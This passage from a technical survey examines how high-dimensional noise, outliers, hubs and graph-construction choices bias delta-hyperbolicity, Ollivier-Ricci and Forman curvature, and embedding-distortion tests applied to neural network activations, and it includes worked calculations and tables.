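Without its last term, this formula describes a star tree in which point i is at the end of an arm of length √(2d)/2 + aᵢ/2. Each pair sum includes every point of the quartet once, so the arms add the same amount to all three sums and cancel in their differences. What remains in each sum is its two dot-product terms, which together form a normal variable with variance 1. L − M is therefore the difference between the largest and the middle of three nearly independent standard normal variables, which averages 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85. Since L − M equals 2δ, the mean relative delta is about 0.85/√(2d), or 0.60/√d.

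The maximum over all quartets is larger. If one of three standard normal numbers exceeds both others by t, it also exceeds their average by t. The difference between that number and the average has variance 3/2, so the probability of such a gap is at most exp(−t²/3). Let N be the number of quartets, counting each three times because any of its three sums could be the largest. The expected number of gaps above t falls below one at about t = √(3 ln N), which gives a rough upper estimate of √(3 ln N)/√(2d) for δ_rel. With 1,000 points and a fixed base point, N is about 500 million and t is 7.75.

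| Dimension d | Typical distance | Mean relative delta | Rough upper estimate of δ_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.0 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

The values in both columns are divided by the typical distance. The diameter of 1,000 such points is four to five units longer than that distance, and the exact normal tail is smaller than the bound. Dividing by the diameter and using the exact tail lowers the upper estimate to about 0.20 at d = 512 and 0.08 at d = 4,096. The true maximum is probably even lower, because the quartets share points and so are not independent.

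Even so, these figures for noise are similar to the 0.17 to 0.26 that Khrulkov and colleagues measured for image features and called strongly hyperbolic. Whether noise could explain a particular measurement depends on how many directions the data vary in, which the section on effective dimension covers. The estimate also rises slowly with sample size, increasing by about 16% from 1,000 to 10,000 points.

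The effect remains when every vector is rescaled to length one. Rescaling removes only the length terms aᵢ, which had already cancelled, so the mean relative delta stays at 0.60/√d. Cosine distance doubles it to 1.20/√d, because squaring a distance doubles its small relative fluctuations. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance could therefore double δ_rel without any change in how the data are organised (own calculations).

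### A check against simulated triangles

Murtagh used simulations to test the approximation behind these figures, although he measured triangles instead of δ. He studied ultrametric distances, which correspond to a tree whose leaves are all equally far from the root. With these distances, the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. For each of several dimensions, he drew 100 Gaussian points, sampled 300 triangles and counted those whose two larger angles differed by at most two degrees.

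The leading-order formula also predicts these counts. In a nearly equilateral triangle, small differences between the sides produce differences between the angles, and the difference between any two angles has a standard deviation of 1.5/√d radians. The last column gives the share of triangles that should therefore pass Murtagh's test (own calculation).

| Dimension | Nearly equilateral | Isosceles with a short base | Total passing | Predicted total |
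|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The agreement is close even at 20 dimensions, where we would expect a leading-order formula to be inaccurate. The small shortfall at the top may come from sampling. If Murtagh drew the three corners with replacement, about 3% of his triangles would contain the same point twice. Points drawn uniformly from a cube and random strings of zeros and ones gave nearly the same totals as Gaussian points, so the effect does not depend on the normal distribution.

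Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure. His own counts for unclustered points support the simplicity but not the hierarchy. Grouping would produce isosceles triangles with a short base, in which two points are close together and the third is farther away. These triangles disappear as the dimension grows, and the total number of ultrametric triangles rises only because nearly all triangles become equilateral. Murtagh acknowledges that equal distances satisfy the ultrametric condition trivially.

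He also simulated two Gaussian clusters of 100 points each, with centres 10 standard deviations apart on every coordinate. At 20,000 dimensions, 74% of the triangles were isosceles with a short base and 22% were equilateral. Two clusters should produce about these shares, since three points drawn at random all fall in the same cluster about 25% of the time (own calculation). The two shares added up to 96%, and to between 98% and 99% in five further runs. This total was almost the same without clusters, so only the split between the two kinds of triangle showed that clusters existed.

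### Effective dimension

Activations rarely vary equally in all directions. If the variances along the principal directions of the data (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is

d_eff = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

d_eff equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance. Repeating the calculation above with unequal variances gives a typical distance of √(2Σλⱼ) and a standard deviation of √(Σλⱼ²/Σλⱼ). Their ratio is √(2 d_eff), the same as before with d_eff in place of d. The mean relative delta of unstructured Gaussian data is therefore about 0.60/√d_eff. The theorem about the regular simplex also depends on d_eff, since its condition on the eigenvalues, as Murtagh quotes it, is that 1/d_eff tends to zero.

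The effective dimension can be far below the number of coordinates. If 50 of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, the effective dimension is only 162, and the mean relative delta is 0.047 instead of 0.009 (own calculation). The formula becomes unreliable when one or two directions dominate, because the dot products in a quartet are no longer nearly independent.

When the data contain no tree, δ_rel therefore mostly reflects effective dimension. If training raised a layer's effective dimension from 50 to 200, the mean δ_rel would fall by half, from 0.085 to 0.042, and a plot would suggest that the layer had become more tree-like. Comparisons between layers or models have the same problem, because a lower δ_rel could come from a hierarchy or from variance spread over more directions. Computing the effective dimension of the same activations alongside δ_rel takes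 little compute.

With 1,000 points and a fixed base point, the rough upper estimate for the maximum is 7.75/√(2 d_eff). Below an effective dimension of about 90, this exceeds 0.586, the highest value that Euclidean distances allow, so it adds no limit on the δ_rel of noise. In that range, one has to simulate noise with the same eigenvalues to find its δ_rel.

### One distant point

The denominator of δ_rel, the diameter, depends on just two points, so a single outlier can inflate it.

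Suppose all the points in a set lie within 20 of each other and one more point, o, is added at a distance of 1,000. In a quartet of o and three ordinary points x, y and z, let d(o, x) + d(y, z) be the largest sum. It exceeds d(o, y) + d(x, z) by at most 2d(x, y), because swapping x and y changes each distance by at most d(x, y). So 2δ is at most 40 for every quartet, and δ_rel is at most 40/1,000 = 0.04, however the ordinary points are arranged (own derivation).

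The corners of a square with a diagonal of 20 have a δ_rel of 0.586. Adding a point 1,000 away, equally far from all four corners, reduces this to 0.012, although the distances among the corners have not changed. Such a point also reduces the mean relative delta if the denominator is the diameter. The mean distance, which Țifrea and colleagues used as their denominator, is much less sensitive to outliers. If 1,000 points have a mean distance of 15, replacing one of them with a point 1,000 away raises the mean only to about 17 (own calculations).

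In their study of language model hidden states, Yang and colleagues estimate δ from sampled quartets and divide it by the largest distance observed in the set. One token with an unusually long activation vector could therefore make a whole prompt look tree-like. Repeating the measurement without the most distant tokens, or dividing by the mean or median distance instead, would show whether outliers caused the result. Yang and colleagues also leave out the factor of 2 in our definition of δ_rel, so their values have to be doubled for comparison.

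### Delta plots

Biologists faced a similar problem earlier. Standard methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees produce a tree from any table of distances, even a random one. Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, proposed a way to check beforehand whether the distances are tree-like enough to justify one. Holland (2001), in *Evolutionary Analyses of Large Data Sets*, the doctoral thesis in which the method first took shape, gives the details. Each quartet receives the score

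(L − M) / (L − S),

which lies between 0 and 1. A delta plot is a histogram of these scores, and their average summarises the data set. Biologists also call the score δ, but it is a different quantity from Gromov's δ.

The distances among any four points can be represented by a rectangle with an arm attached to each corner. If the rectangle has short sides of length s and long sides of length l, then L − M = 2s and L − S = 2l, so the score is s/l. The short side s is Gromov's δ. When s is zero, the rectangle becomes the middle branch of a tree, which has length l and separates the points into two pairs. The score therefore compares the departure from a tree with the length of this branch, whereas δ_rel compares it with the diameter. The score does not depend on the arms, so it is unaffected by the long arms that push δ_rel towards zero for high-dimensional noise. An outlier also has little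 influence, because it belongs to only 0.4% of the quartets in a set of 1,000 points.

Any quartet in a tree with a middle link scores 0, and a square scores 1. Gaussian noise averages 0.5 in any high dimension. In the calculation above, the three sums differ only by independent normal numbers, and any set of values for these is as likely as the same set with all signs reversed. Reversing the signs swaps the largest and smallest sums and turns a score of q into 1 − q, so the average is 0.5. The scores vary widely, with half of the noise quartets between 0.27 and 0.73 and about 9% below 0.1 (own calculation), so a few tree-like quartets are no evidence of a tree.

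Mean relative delta and the average quartet score can disagree about which data are more tree-like. An example is pure noise in 4,096 dimensions and a tree with the same noise added to its distances. The tree's middle link has length 4, which is long relative to the noise but short relative to the typical distance of 90. In the tree, S is far below the other two sums, so L − M is the absolute difference between two normal numbers and has a mean of 1.13. In pure noise, L − M is the gap between the top two of three normal numbers and has a mean of 0.85. The tree therefore has a higher mean relative delta than the noise, 0.012 against 0.009, which makes it appear slightly less tree-like. The average quartet score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.13 for the tree and 0.5 for the noise (own calculation).

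An intermediate score is harder to interpret, because a few clusters are enough to produce one. Two well-separated, equally large clusters of pure noise average about 0.31, because 38% of quartets have two points in each cluster and score close to 0, while the rest behave like noise. Four such clusters, all equally far apart, average about 0.15 (own calculation). Clusters form a tree with only one level of grouping, and the average score cannot be used to distinguish this tree from a deeper hierarchy with some noise.

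Scores for real languages are in this intermediate range. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* (Murawaki, 2015) lists published averages of 0.22 for Indo-European languages, 0.25 for Ainu dialects and 0.41 for Polynesian languages. Murawaki calculated an average of 0.35 for Japanese and its relatives. He notes that there is no known statistical test for comparing two such averages. He also simulated dialects that never split from one another and only exchanged words with their neighbours. When small dialects surrounded one large central dialect, the resulting vocabularies still looked tree-like, so a low score does not reveal what process produced the distances.

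The score's main weakness appears when L − S is tiny. If all three sums are equal, the score is 0/0, and Holland sets it to 0 "as this corresponds to a star-tree". But sums of 100.001, 100.000 and 100.000 give a score of 1, the worst possible, although δ is only 0.0005. A perfect star tree scores 0, but the same star with any symmetric noise, however small, scores 0.5 on average. A plain average gives these unresolved quartets as much weight as quartets with a long middle link.

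One remedy is to divide the mean of L − M by the mean of L − S, so that quartets with a tiny denominator carry little weight. This ratio is still 0.5 for Gaussian noise and 0 for an exact branching tree (own calculation). Linguists often report a second index, the Q-residual, alongside the quartet score. *A phylogenetic classification of the Je language family* describes it as adjusted for scaling effects and as a more direct measure of divergence from a strict tree. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East Polynesian lunar calendars* compares 48 traditional lists of the nights of the moon and reports both indices. One list has a quartet score of 0.21 and a Q-residual of 0.010, and another has 0.31 and 0.013, so the two indices are on very different scales and need separate reference values.

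Holland considers a random sample of quartets good enough when there are more than about 100 items. She also averages the score over all quartets that contain a given item, which ranks the items by how much they make the data less tree-like. For activations, the same average would identify the tokens or images responsible for a poor score.

### Random distances instead of random points

Random data do not always have a small δ_rel. Houedry and colleagues study random metric spaces in which the distances, not the points, are independent random numbers. Such a space can be constructed by drawing every distance from the whole numbers between r and 2r. The triangle inequality then always holds, because any two sides of a triangle add up to at least 2r and the third side is at most 2r.

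With enough points, some quartet will have two opposite distances of 2r and four distances of r. Its three sums of opposite distances are 4r, 2r and 2r, so its δ is r and its δ_rel is 1, the largest value possible in any metric space. There are three choices for which opposite pair is long, and for r = 10 each has a probability of one in 1.8 million in a given quartet. A set of 100 points should therefore contain about seven such quartets, and a set of 1,000 points about 70,000 (own calculation).

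In one precise sense, a typical finite metric space also has all its distances within a factor of two of each other. Houedry and colleagues cite a theorem about a metric chosen uniformly at random from all metrics on n points whose distances are whole numbers up to 2r. As n grows, the probability that all the distances lie between r and 2r approaches 1 exponentially fast. Dense random graphs show the same pattern with r = 1. If every pair of nodes is linked with a fixed probability, almost every large graph has only the distances 1 and 2.

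δ_rel is close to 0 for Gaussian points but equals 1 for independent distances, mainly because the independent distances vary more. For Gaussian points, the standard deviation of the distances is 1/√(2d) of their mean, or 1% at d = 4,096. For distances spread evenly between r and 2r, it is 19% of the mean, regardless of the number of points. Taking the maximum over quartets exaggerates the difference, since the mean relative delta of the evenly spread distances is only about 0.18. The average quartet score is 0.5 in both cases, because the three sums are equally likely to come in any order and vary symmetrically around their mean (own calculations).

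Houedry and colleagues prove that their batch estimate comes close to the true δ for these spaces. The proof works because quartets that share no point are independent, and most pairs of quartets share no point. Independent distances also produce many extreme quartets, so small batches have a good chance of containing some. A small batch is less likely to contain the extreme quartet in a data set whose δ depends on four unusual points.

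They acknowledge that independence can be a restrictive assumption, but suggest it may not be overly restrictive, because the distances in some of their graph data sets roughly follow a log-normal distribution. This does not support the assumption, because a histogram of distances shows how often each length occurs, not whether the distance from A to B helps predict the distance from A to C. In a set of activations it usually does, since an unusually long vector tends to be far from all the others.

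## Ollivier-Ricci curvature: definition, convergence and bias

Delta-hyperbolicity gives one number for a whole data set. Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which Yann Ollivier introduced in 2009, gives a number for every edge of a graph, so it can describe data that are curved in one region and flat in another. The idea comes from smooth geometry, where curvature affects how far the points of a small ball travel when the ball slides onto another around a nearby point. On average, they travel a shorter distance than the ball's centre on a sphere, the same distance in flat space, and a longer distance in hyperbolic space.

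For two nodes x and y of a graph, the curvature is

κ(x, y) = 1 − W₁(μₓ, μᵧ) / d(x, y).

Here μₓ is one unit of mass spread over the neighbourhood of x, and d(x, y) is the distance between the nodes. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. Hehl (2024), in *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature of Regular Graphs*, compares it to moving piles of earth. A transport plan may split the mass of one node among several destinations. If both neighbourhoods have the same number of nodes and each node holds the same mass, at least one optimal plan pairs the nodes one to one. Mass that the two neighbourhoods share can stay where it is.

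### Two edges by hand

The examples below use non-lazy neighbourhoods, which spread a node's mass equally over its neighbours and leave none on the node itself. Distance is hop count, the number of links on the shortest path.

In a triangle with corners x, y and z, μₓ puts 1/2 on y and 1/2 on z, while μᵧ puts 1/2 on x and 1/2 on z. The mass on z stays, and the mass of 1/2 on y moves one hop to x, so W₁ = 1/2 and κ = 1/2.

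An edge xy inside a tree has negative curvature when both endpoints have three neighbours. The neighbours of x are y, a and b, and those of y are x, c and d, each with mass 1/3. An optimal plan moves y to c (one hop), a to x (one hop) and b to d (three hops, through x and y). The mass moves 5/3 hops on average, so κ = 1 − 5/3 = −2/3.

With k neighbours at each end, the tree edge has κ = −2 + 4/k, because the mass on all but two of the neighbours at one end has to move three hops (own calculation). This approaches −2 as k grows. *Ollivier-Ricci curvature convergence in random geometric graphs* (van der Hoorn, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) gives −2 and 1 as the lower and upper limits for one-hop neighbourhoods, with complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has a link, at the upper end. *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature of Riemannian Manifolds and Directed Graphs* (Wiesler, 2025) illustrates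 the signs with three pictures, in which a tightly linked cluster has positive curvature, a grid has zero curvature and a tree has negative curvature.

### From activations to a distribution of curvatures

Activations do not come with a graph, so researchers have to build one. Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025), in *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, did this for small image classifiers. At each layer they linked two data points if either was among the k nearest neighbours of the other. They measured distance in hops, ignoring edge lengths, and computed κ for the edges using non-lazy neighbourhoods.

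Each step has alternatives. Instead of fixing k, one can connect all pairs of nodes within a fixed radius. The edges can keep their lengths, and the mass can cover a larger ball than the immediate neighbours. A share α of the mass, called the idleness, can stay on the node itself. The table shows how these choices change κ for a single edge in four small examples (own calculations).

| Choice | Example | κ with one option | κ with another |
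|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours k | Adjacent points on a long, evenly spaced line, hop counts | k = 2: 0 | k = 4: 0.5 |
| Edge weights | Side of length 1 in a four-sided ring with sides 1, 2, 1.2 and 2 | Hops: 0 | Lengths: −0.1 |
| Size of neighbourhood | Ring of five nodes | One hop: 0 | Two hops: 0.75 |
| Idleness α | Triangle with five extra nodes attached to one corner, edge from that corner | α = 0: −0.07 | α = 1/2: +0.04 |

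A straight line has no curvature, so the value of 0.5 in the first row comes entirely from the graph. Measuring distance by edge length instead of hops reduces it to zero. Raising k far enough makes any data set look positively curved. When k reaches the number of points minus one, every pair of points shares an edge and κ is just below 1 on every edge.

The idleness α also changes the scale of the curvature. Ollivier considered α = 0 and α = 1/2, while Lin, Lu and Yau proposed dividing κ by 1 − α and letting α approach 1. An edge of a triangle has curvature 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5 under these three conventions (own calculation), so published values are comparable only if they use the same convention. Hehl proves that on regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, a positive Lin-Lu-Yau curvature rules out a negative value at α = 0. On other graphs the two curvatures can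 have opposite signs, as in the last row of the table. Nearest-neighbour graphs are usually not regular, because one point can be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

For vectors of length one, Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order, so they give the same k-nearest-neighbour graph and the same hop counts. If the vectors differ in length, the two distances can give different neighbours and therefore a different graph.

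The last choice is how to find the optimal transport plan. The number of steps in the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of neighbours, and the calculation must be repeated for every edge. Sinkhorn's method is a faster approximation, but it spreads the mass more widely than the optimal plan does. This moves the mass farther in total, so κ comes out too low, and a small positive value can become negative. Hehl and colleagues also tried a combinatorial approximation and report results consistent with the exact ones.

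An edge with negative curvature may be a mistake in the graph. When a link short-circuits a curve, the neighbourhoods at its ends are far apart along the curve, which makes its curvature negative, as in a tree. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2025), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, use this in an algorithm that combines curvature with an estimate of distance distortion to find and remove spurious links from nearest-neighbour graphs.

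### The smooth limit

On a smooth space of m dimensions, Ollivier spread the mass evenly over balls of radius ε. He proved that for small balls and nearby points

κ(x, y) ≈ ε² Ric / (2(m + 2)),

where Ric is the Ricci curvature at x in the direction of y. It is the sum of the curvatures of m − 1 perpendicular planes that all contain this direction. Some of the literature calls it an average instead, including van der Hoorn and colleagues, but the factor 2(m + 2) requires the sum. Each coordinate of a random point in the ball has a mean square of ε²/(m + 2), and each of the m − 1 directions perpendicular to the path contributes half of that times its curvature (own derivation). In two dimensions there is only one plane, so the sum and the average agree.

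On a sphere of radius 1 in ordinary space, Ric is 1 and κ is only about ε²/8, or 0.005 for ε = 0.2. For a fixed Ric, κ shrinks as the dimension grows, from ε²/8 at m = 2 to ε²/24 at m = 10 and ε²/204 at m = 100. If every plane has sectional curvature 1 instead, Ric grows with the dimension and κ approaches ε²/2. Values such as 0.5 or −2/3 are far outside the range in which this formula applies. On the unit sphere, the formula gives 0.5 only for balls of radius 2, which are not small (own calculations).

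### How many points convergence needs

A sample of points approximates a smooth space only if it is dense enough. Van der Hoorn, Lippner and colleagues (2020), in *Ollivier curvature of random geometric graphs converges to Ricci curvature*, proved the first convergence theorem for random graphs. They scatter n points uniformly at random over a smooth space, link all pairs within a connection radius, and spread each point's mass over a ball whose radius may be larger than the connection radius. If the length of each link is the true distance along the surface, the rescaled κ converges to Ric as n grows, provided both radii shrink slowly enough. When the radii are equal, the proof applies only if the number of neighbours per point grows faster than n^(2/3), which is 100 for a sample of 1,000. When the ball is larger, the number of neighbours can grow almost as slowly as a logarithm, but the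 ball then has to contain almost the entire graph.

For hop counts, the theorem covers only two-dimensional surfaces and requires the ball to be many hops wide. Van der Hoorn and colleagues argue that the usual one-hop version cannot converge, because its values always lie between −2 and 1 while Ricci curvature can be any number, and because a small enough piece of any smooth space looks flat. They ran simulations on a sphere, a flat torus and a closed surface of constant negative curvature, with up to 131,072 points. When the links had their true lengths, κ approached the correct values, even in graphs much sparser than the proof allows. With hop counts, they could not simulate graphs large enough to see convergence.

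García Trillos and Weber (2023), in *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds*, give an explicit bound on the error. With true distances along the surface, κ/ε² differs from Ric/(2(m + 2)) by at most a constant times

ε + (log n)^p / (n^(1/m) ε³),

where p depends only on the dimension. The first term requires small balls. The second requires enough points, roughly n far above ε^(−3m), which matches the condition that van der Hoorn and colleagues found for equal radii. The table gives this threshold without the unknown constant and the logarithm, so only the orders of magnitude mean anything (own calculation). The radius ε is relative to the size of the curved features, such as the radius of a sphere.

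| Dimension m | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 33,000 | 30 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1 billion | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |

Setting the two terms equal gives the best radius for a given number of points. Halving the bound then takes about 256 times as many points in two dimensions, and about a trillion times as many in ten (own calculation).

In one experiment, Hehl and colleagues used a test set of 1,000 images, which could be enough for a two-dimensional surface with large balls but not for a ten-dimensional one. They cite both convergence results to justify their graphs, arguing that neighbourhood graphs preserve Ricci curvature when the sample is dense enough. But neither result covers the hop counts over one-hop neighbourhoods that they used. Their values validly measure how well linked the graph is and may well track what training does to the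 data, but the theorems don't justify reading them as the curvature of an underlying surface.

As described, the numerical test by García Trillos and Weber is not evidence that 1,000 points are enough. They sampled between 500 and 1,500 points from a sphere and found that almost all edges had a curvature near the expected value of 1. But their printed settings give finite lengths only to links shorter than a tenth of the ball radius, while their theorem requires this cutoff to be at least twice the radius. With the printed cutoff, a point would have on average fewer than 0.1 others within range (own calculation), so the graph would be almost entirely disconnected. The printed values may be a mistake.

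### Bending and uneven density

Researchers who can observe a surface only through its points do not know the distances along it. They can use straight-line distances instead, but a straight line between two points on a curved surface is shorter than the path along the surface by an amount proportional to the cube of the distance. When the points are about ε apart, the effect of intrinsic curvature on the transport cost is also cubic in ε. The error is therefore of the same order as the signal, and making the balls smaller does not reduce it relative to the signal.

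A circle of radius 1 has no intrinsic curvature, but straight-line distances can make it appear to have some. If the mass is spread over all points within a distance ε along the circle, and x and y are much closer together than ε, then κ is 0 with distances along the circle. With straight-line distances it is about ε²/6, which is more than the ε²/8 of a sphere of the same radius (own calculation). García Trillos and Weber propose estimating how sharply the surface bends at each point and adding a cubic correction to the straight-line distance. This turns an estimate of extrinsic curvature into an estimate of intrinsic curvature, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the bending.

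Both convergence theorems also assume that the points cover the surface evenly. *Coarse Ricci Curvature of Weighted Riemannian Manifolds* (Arnaudon, Li and Petko, 2025) shows that with uneven sampling, the graph's curvature converges to a generalised Ricci tensor, which depends on the density of the points as well as on the surface. Density alone can make κ positive. In a flat two-dimensional Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1, balls of a fixed small radius ε give a κ of about ε²/4, twice that of the unit sphere, because every ball contains more points on the side facing the cloud's centre, which draws the centres of mass of neighbouring balls together (own calculation). Activations are rarely spread evenly, so a positive value could reflect clustering around a mean rather than a curved surface.

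### What high-dimensional noise does to the graph

In high dimensions, the neighbourhoods of two linked points hardly overlap, even if the data have no structure. For example, if 1,000 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions are linked at a radius that gives each ten neighbours on average, linked vectors have a cosine of at least 0.084 and typically about 0.096. Two neighbours of the same vector then have an expected cosine of only 0.096², or 0.009, so they are barely more likely to be linked than two random vectors. The table gives rough estimates of how many neighbours two linked points share (own calculations).

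| Structureless data | Shared neighbours, with ten per point on average |
|---|---|
| Points spread over a flat plane | 5.9 |
| Random vectors of length one, 10 dimensions | 2 |
| The same, 50 dimensions | 0.6 |
| The same, 768 dimensions | 0.2 |
| Limit of infinitely many dimensions | 0.1 |

With so few triangles, the graph around an edge looks like a tree, so hop counts give it a negative curvature. In the limit, κ is roughly −1.1 for this sample. It would be −1.6 for a tree in which both endpoints have eleven neighbours, the average for the ends of an edge in this graph. The value for the noise is less negative because, with only 1,000 points, some neighbours of x are within two hops of a neighbour of y by chance. With more points and the same number of neighbours per point, κ would move closer to the tree value (own calculations). These vectors lie on a sphere, which has positive intrinsic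 curvature, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

Giving the links their true lengths works in two dimensions but makes little difference in 768. Because of distance concentration, nearly all links there are between 1.30 and 1.35 long, so a path's length is almost proportional to its number of hops.

The result is different if the transport cost is the straight-line distance between points rather than the path length through the graph. If all distances were equal, moving a unit of mass between any two points would have the same cost, and κ would equal the share of mass that the two neighbourhoods have in common. For non-lazy neighbourhoods in high-dimensional noise, this share is close to zero. At 768 dimensions, the remaining differences between distances shift κ by only a few hundredths. With an idleness of 1/2 and ten neighbours at each end, the neighbourhoods always share a tenth of their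 mass, because each contains the other's centre, and κ is about 0.1 (own calculations).

The same noise can therefore look strongly hyperbolic, flat or slightly spherical, depending on the transport cost and the idleness. A negative average curvature computed from hop counts is weak evidence of hyperbolic geometry unless it is clearly below the average for noise with a similar effective dimension. A value near zero computed from straight-line distances is also weak evidence of flatness. Comparing layers raises the same problem as it does for δ_rel, because neighbourhoods share fewer points when the variance is spread over more directions.

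### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour graphs have a further problem when the vectors differ in length. Some points, called hubs, are on the neighbour lists of a large number of others. The approximation used earlier for Gaussian noise explains how they arise. Apart from terms that are the same for all candidates, the distance from point i to point j is

aⱼ/2 − gᵢⱼ/√2,

where aⱼ measures how far the squared length of vector j is from the average, in standard deviations, and gᵢⱼ is a random term for the pair. A short vector has a negative aⱼ, which makes it closer to every other point at once.

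For 1,000 points and k = 10, the average point is on ten lists. But the shortest vector is on about 290, a vector of average length is on about two, and roughly 30% of the points are on none. These figures hold in any sufficiently high dimension, because the expression above does not depend on the dimension (own calculation).

Hubs can raise or lower curvature. Two ordinary points often have a hub as a common neighbour, which raises κ for the link between them. In Gaussian noise, the neighbour lists of two random points have 0.6 members in common on average, compared with 0.1 if every point appeared in equally many lists (own calculation). Links to the hub itself tend to have negative κ, because the hub's mass is spread over many points that are not close to the other endpoint. In the example of the triangle with extra nodes attached to one corner, κ at idleness 0 falls towards −1/2 as the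 number of extra nodes grows. Hubs also make the graph irregular, the condition under which idleness can reverse the sign of κ.

Rescaling all vectors to length one removes the hubs caused by differences in length. Another remedy is to link two points only if each is on the other's list of k nearest neighbours, so that no point has more than k links. Hehl and colleagues require only one of the two points to be on the other's list, which links a hub to every point whose list contains it. Under the stricter rule, points that are on no list have no links and drop out of the analysis.

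### Forman curvature

Because optimal transport is slow, some studies use a curvature that Robin Forman introduced in 2003. For an edge in an unweighted graph, it depends only on the degrees of the endpoints, meaning their numbers of neighbours:

F(x, y) = 4 − deg(x) − deg(y).

Augmented Forman curvature adds 3 for every triangle that contains the edge, or equivalently for every neighbour x and y share. Neither version requires a transport plan. The table compares both with non-lazy Ollivier-Ricci curvature (own calculations).

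| Edge in | Ollivier-Ricci | Forman | Augmented Forman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Tree, three neighbours per node | −0.67 | −2 | −2 |
| Square grid | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Tree, four neighbours per node | −1 | −4 | −4 |

In the last two rows, both versions of Forman curvature give a flat square grid the same value as a tree, which is not flat, because neither version counts cycles of four links. Ollivier-Ricci curvature separates them, since the mass on each neighbour in the grid can move straight across a square.

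Plain Forman curvature contains even less information. If every node has k neighbours, it equals 4 − 2k on every edge, however the points are arranged. Hehl and colleagues note that plain Forman curvature cannot reliably distinguish edges within a community from edges between communities, whereas the augmented version can. In their experiments, augmented Forman curvature gave results consistent with exact Ollivier-Ricci curvature, so it is a reasonable substitute for finding clusters.

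Its sign is a poor guide to geometry, however. For the points on a flat plane in the earlier table, the augmented value averages about −0.4, but with 50 neighbours per point instead of ten it would be about −10. Random vectors in 768 dimensions with ten neighbours score about −17 (own calculations). The high-dimensional bias is at least as strong as for hop-count Ollivier-Ricci curvature. When van der Hoorn and colleagues published their theorem, no one had proved that Forman curvature converges to the curvature of a smooth space, and they named it as a good candidate for the next convergence proof.

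## Tests based on embedding error, tree fitting and distance matrices

Delta and Ollivier-Ricci curvature are hard to interpret partly because neither involves an actual hyperbolic space or tree. A more direct test fits the points into several candidate spaces and compares the errors. High-dimensional noise biases these tests too, but researchers can inspect the fitted space or tree.

### Comparing distortion

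To compare spaces, one places the points in the flat plane, on a sphere and in the hyperbolic plane, and moves them until their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. The average distortion is the mean of |d′ − d|/d over all pairs, where d is the original distance between two points and d′ is their distance after embedding. The spaces must have the same number of dimensions, because each extra dimension allows a better fit.

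*SL(n) Representation Learning* (2026) compares spaces by how much they distort, on average, the shortest-path distances in two biochemical networks, KEGG and HumanCyc. The space it proposes had the lowest average distortion, and its largest gains were around nodes where positively and negatively curved regions mix. This pattern is better evidence that the space matches the geometry of the data than the low average alone, since a more flexible space can fit better without matching that geometry.

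For activations, the result depends heavily on the chosen number of dimensions. A flat space of 768 dimensions reproduces the Euclidean distances between BERT-base activations exactly, so no other space can fit them better. In two dimensions, the hyperbolic plane can fit better than the flat plane even when the data are noise, because points in high-dimensional noise are nearly equidistant. The table shows how far some simple two-dimensional arrangements are from equidistant (own calculation for 1,000 points).

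| Arrangement | Standard deviation of distances / mean distance |
|---|---|
| Evenly filled disc in the flat plane | 47% |
| Evenly covered sphere | 44% |
| Circle of radius 5 in the hyperbolic plane | 20% |
| Circle of radius 10 in the hyperbolic plane | 10% |
| Circle of radius 17.3 in the hyperbolic plane | 5% |

On a large hyperbolic circle of radius r, two points separated by an angle θ are about 2r + 2 ln sin(θ/2) apart. The first term is the same for all pairs and grows with r, while the second doesn't depend on r. For points at fixed angles, the ratio between any two distances therefore approaches 1 as the circle grows.

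The remedy is to embed random points of the same dimension in the same way and measure how much lower the distortion of the real data is. The distortion of the random points is called the random floor, and the difference is called the margin. *HPS*, an unreviewed code repository, claims that δ and Ollivier-Ricci curvature are unreliable at the dimensions of language models, and that only the margin below a random-Gaussian floor counts. The theory supports the warning about uncorrected values, but it doesn't support relying only on the margin, because distance concentration also biases distortion and all three measures can be compared with a random baseline.

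Flat data can also produce a hyperbolic distortion well below the floor, because points on a flat plane fit almost perfectly into a very slightly curved hyperbolic plane. A result is therefore convincing evidence of hyperbolic geometry only if the hyperbolic distortion is clearly below both the floor, which rules out noise, and the distortion of the same data in flat space, which rules out flat data.

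The random points should also match the effective dimension of the data, not just the number of coordinates. With an effective dimension of 20, unstructured distances vary more, and about half of their variance comes from random terms for individual pairs, which a two-dimensional embedding can hardly reproduce. The error floor in the hyperbolic plane would be roughly 12%, compared with 6% for random points with equal variances in all 768 dimensions (own estimate, using standard deviations and the largest circle in the table). A real but noisy tree could have an error above 6% and so fail a test against the lower floor.

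### Curvature, optimisers and rounding

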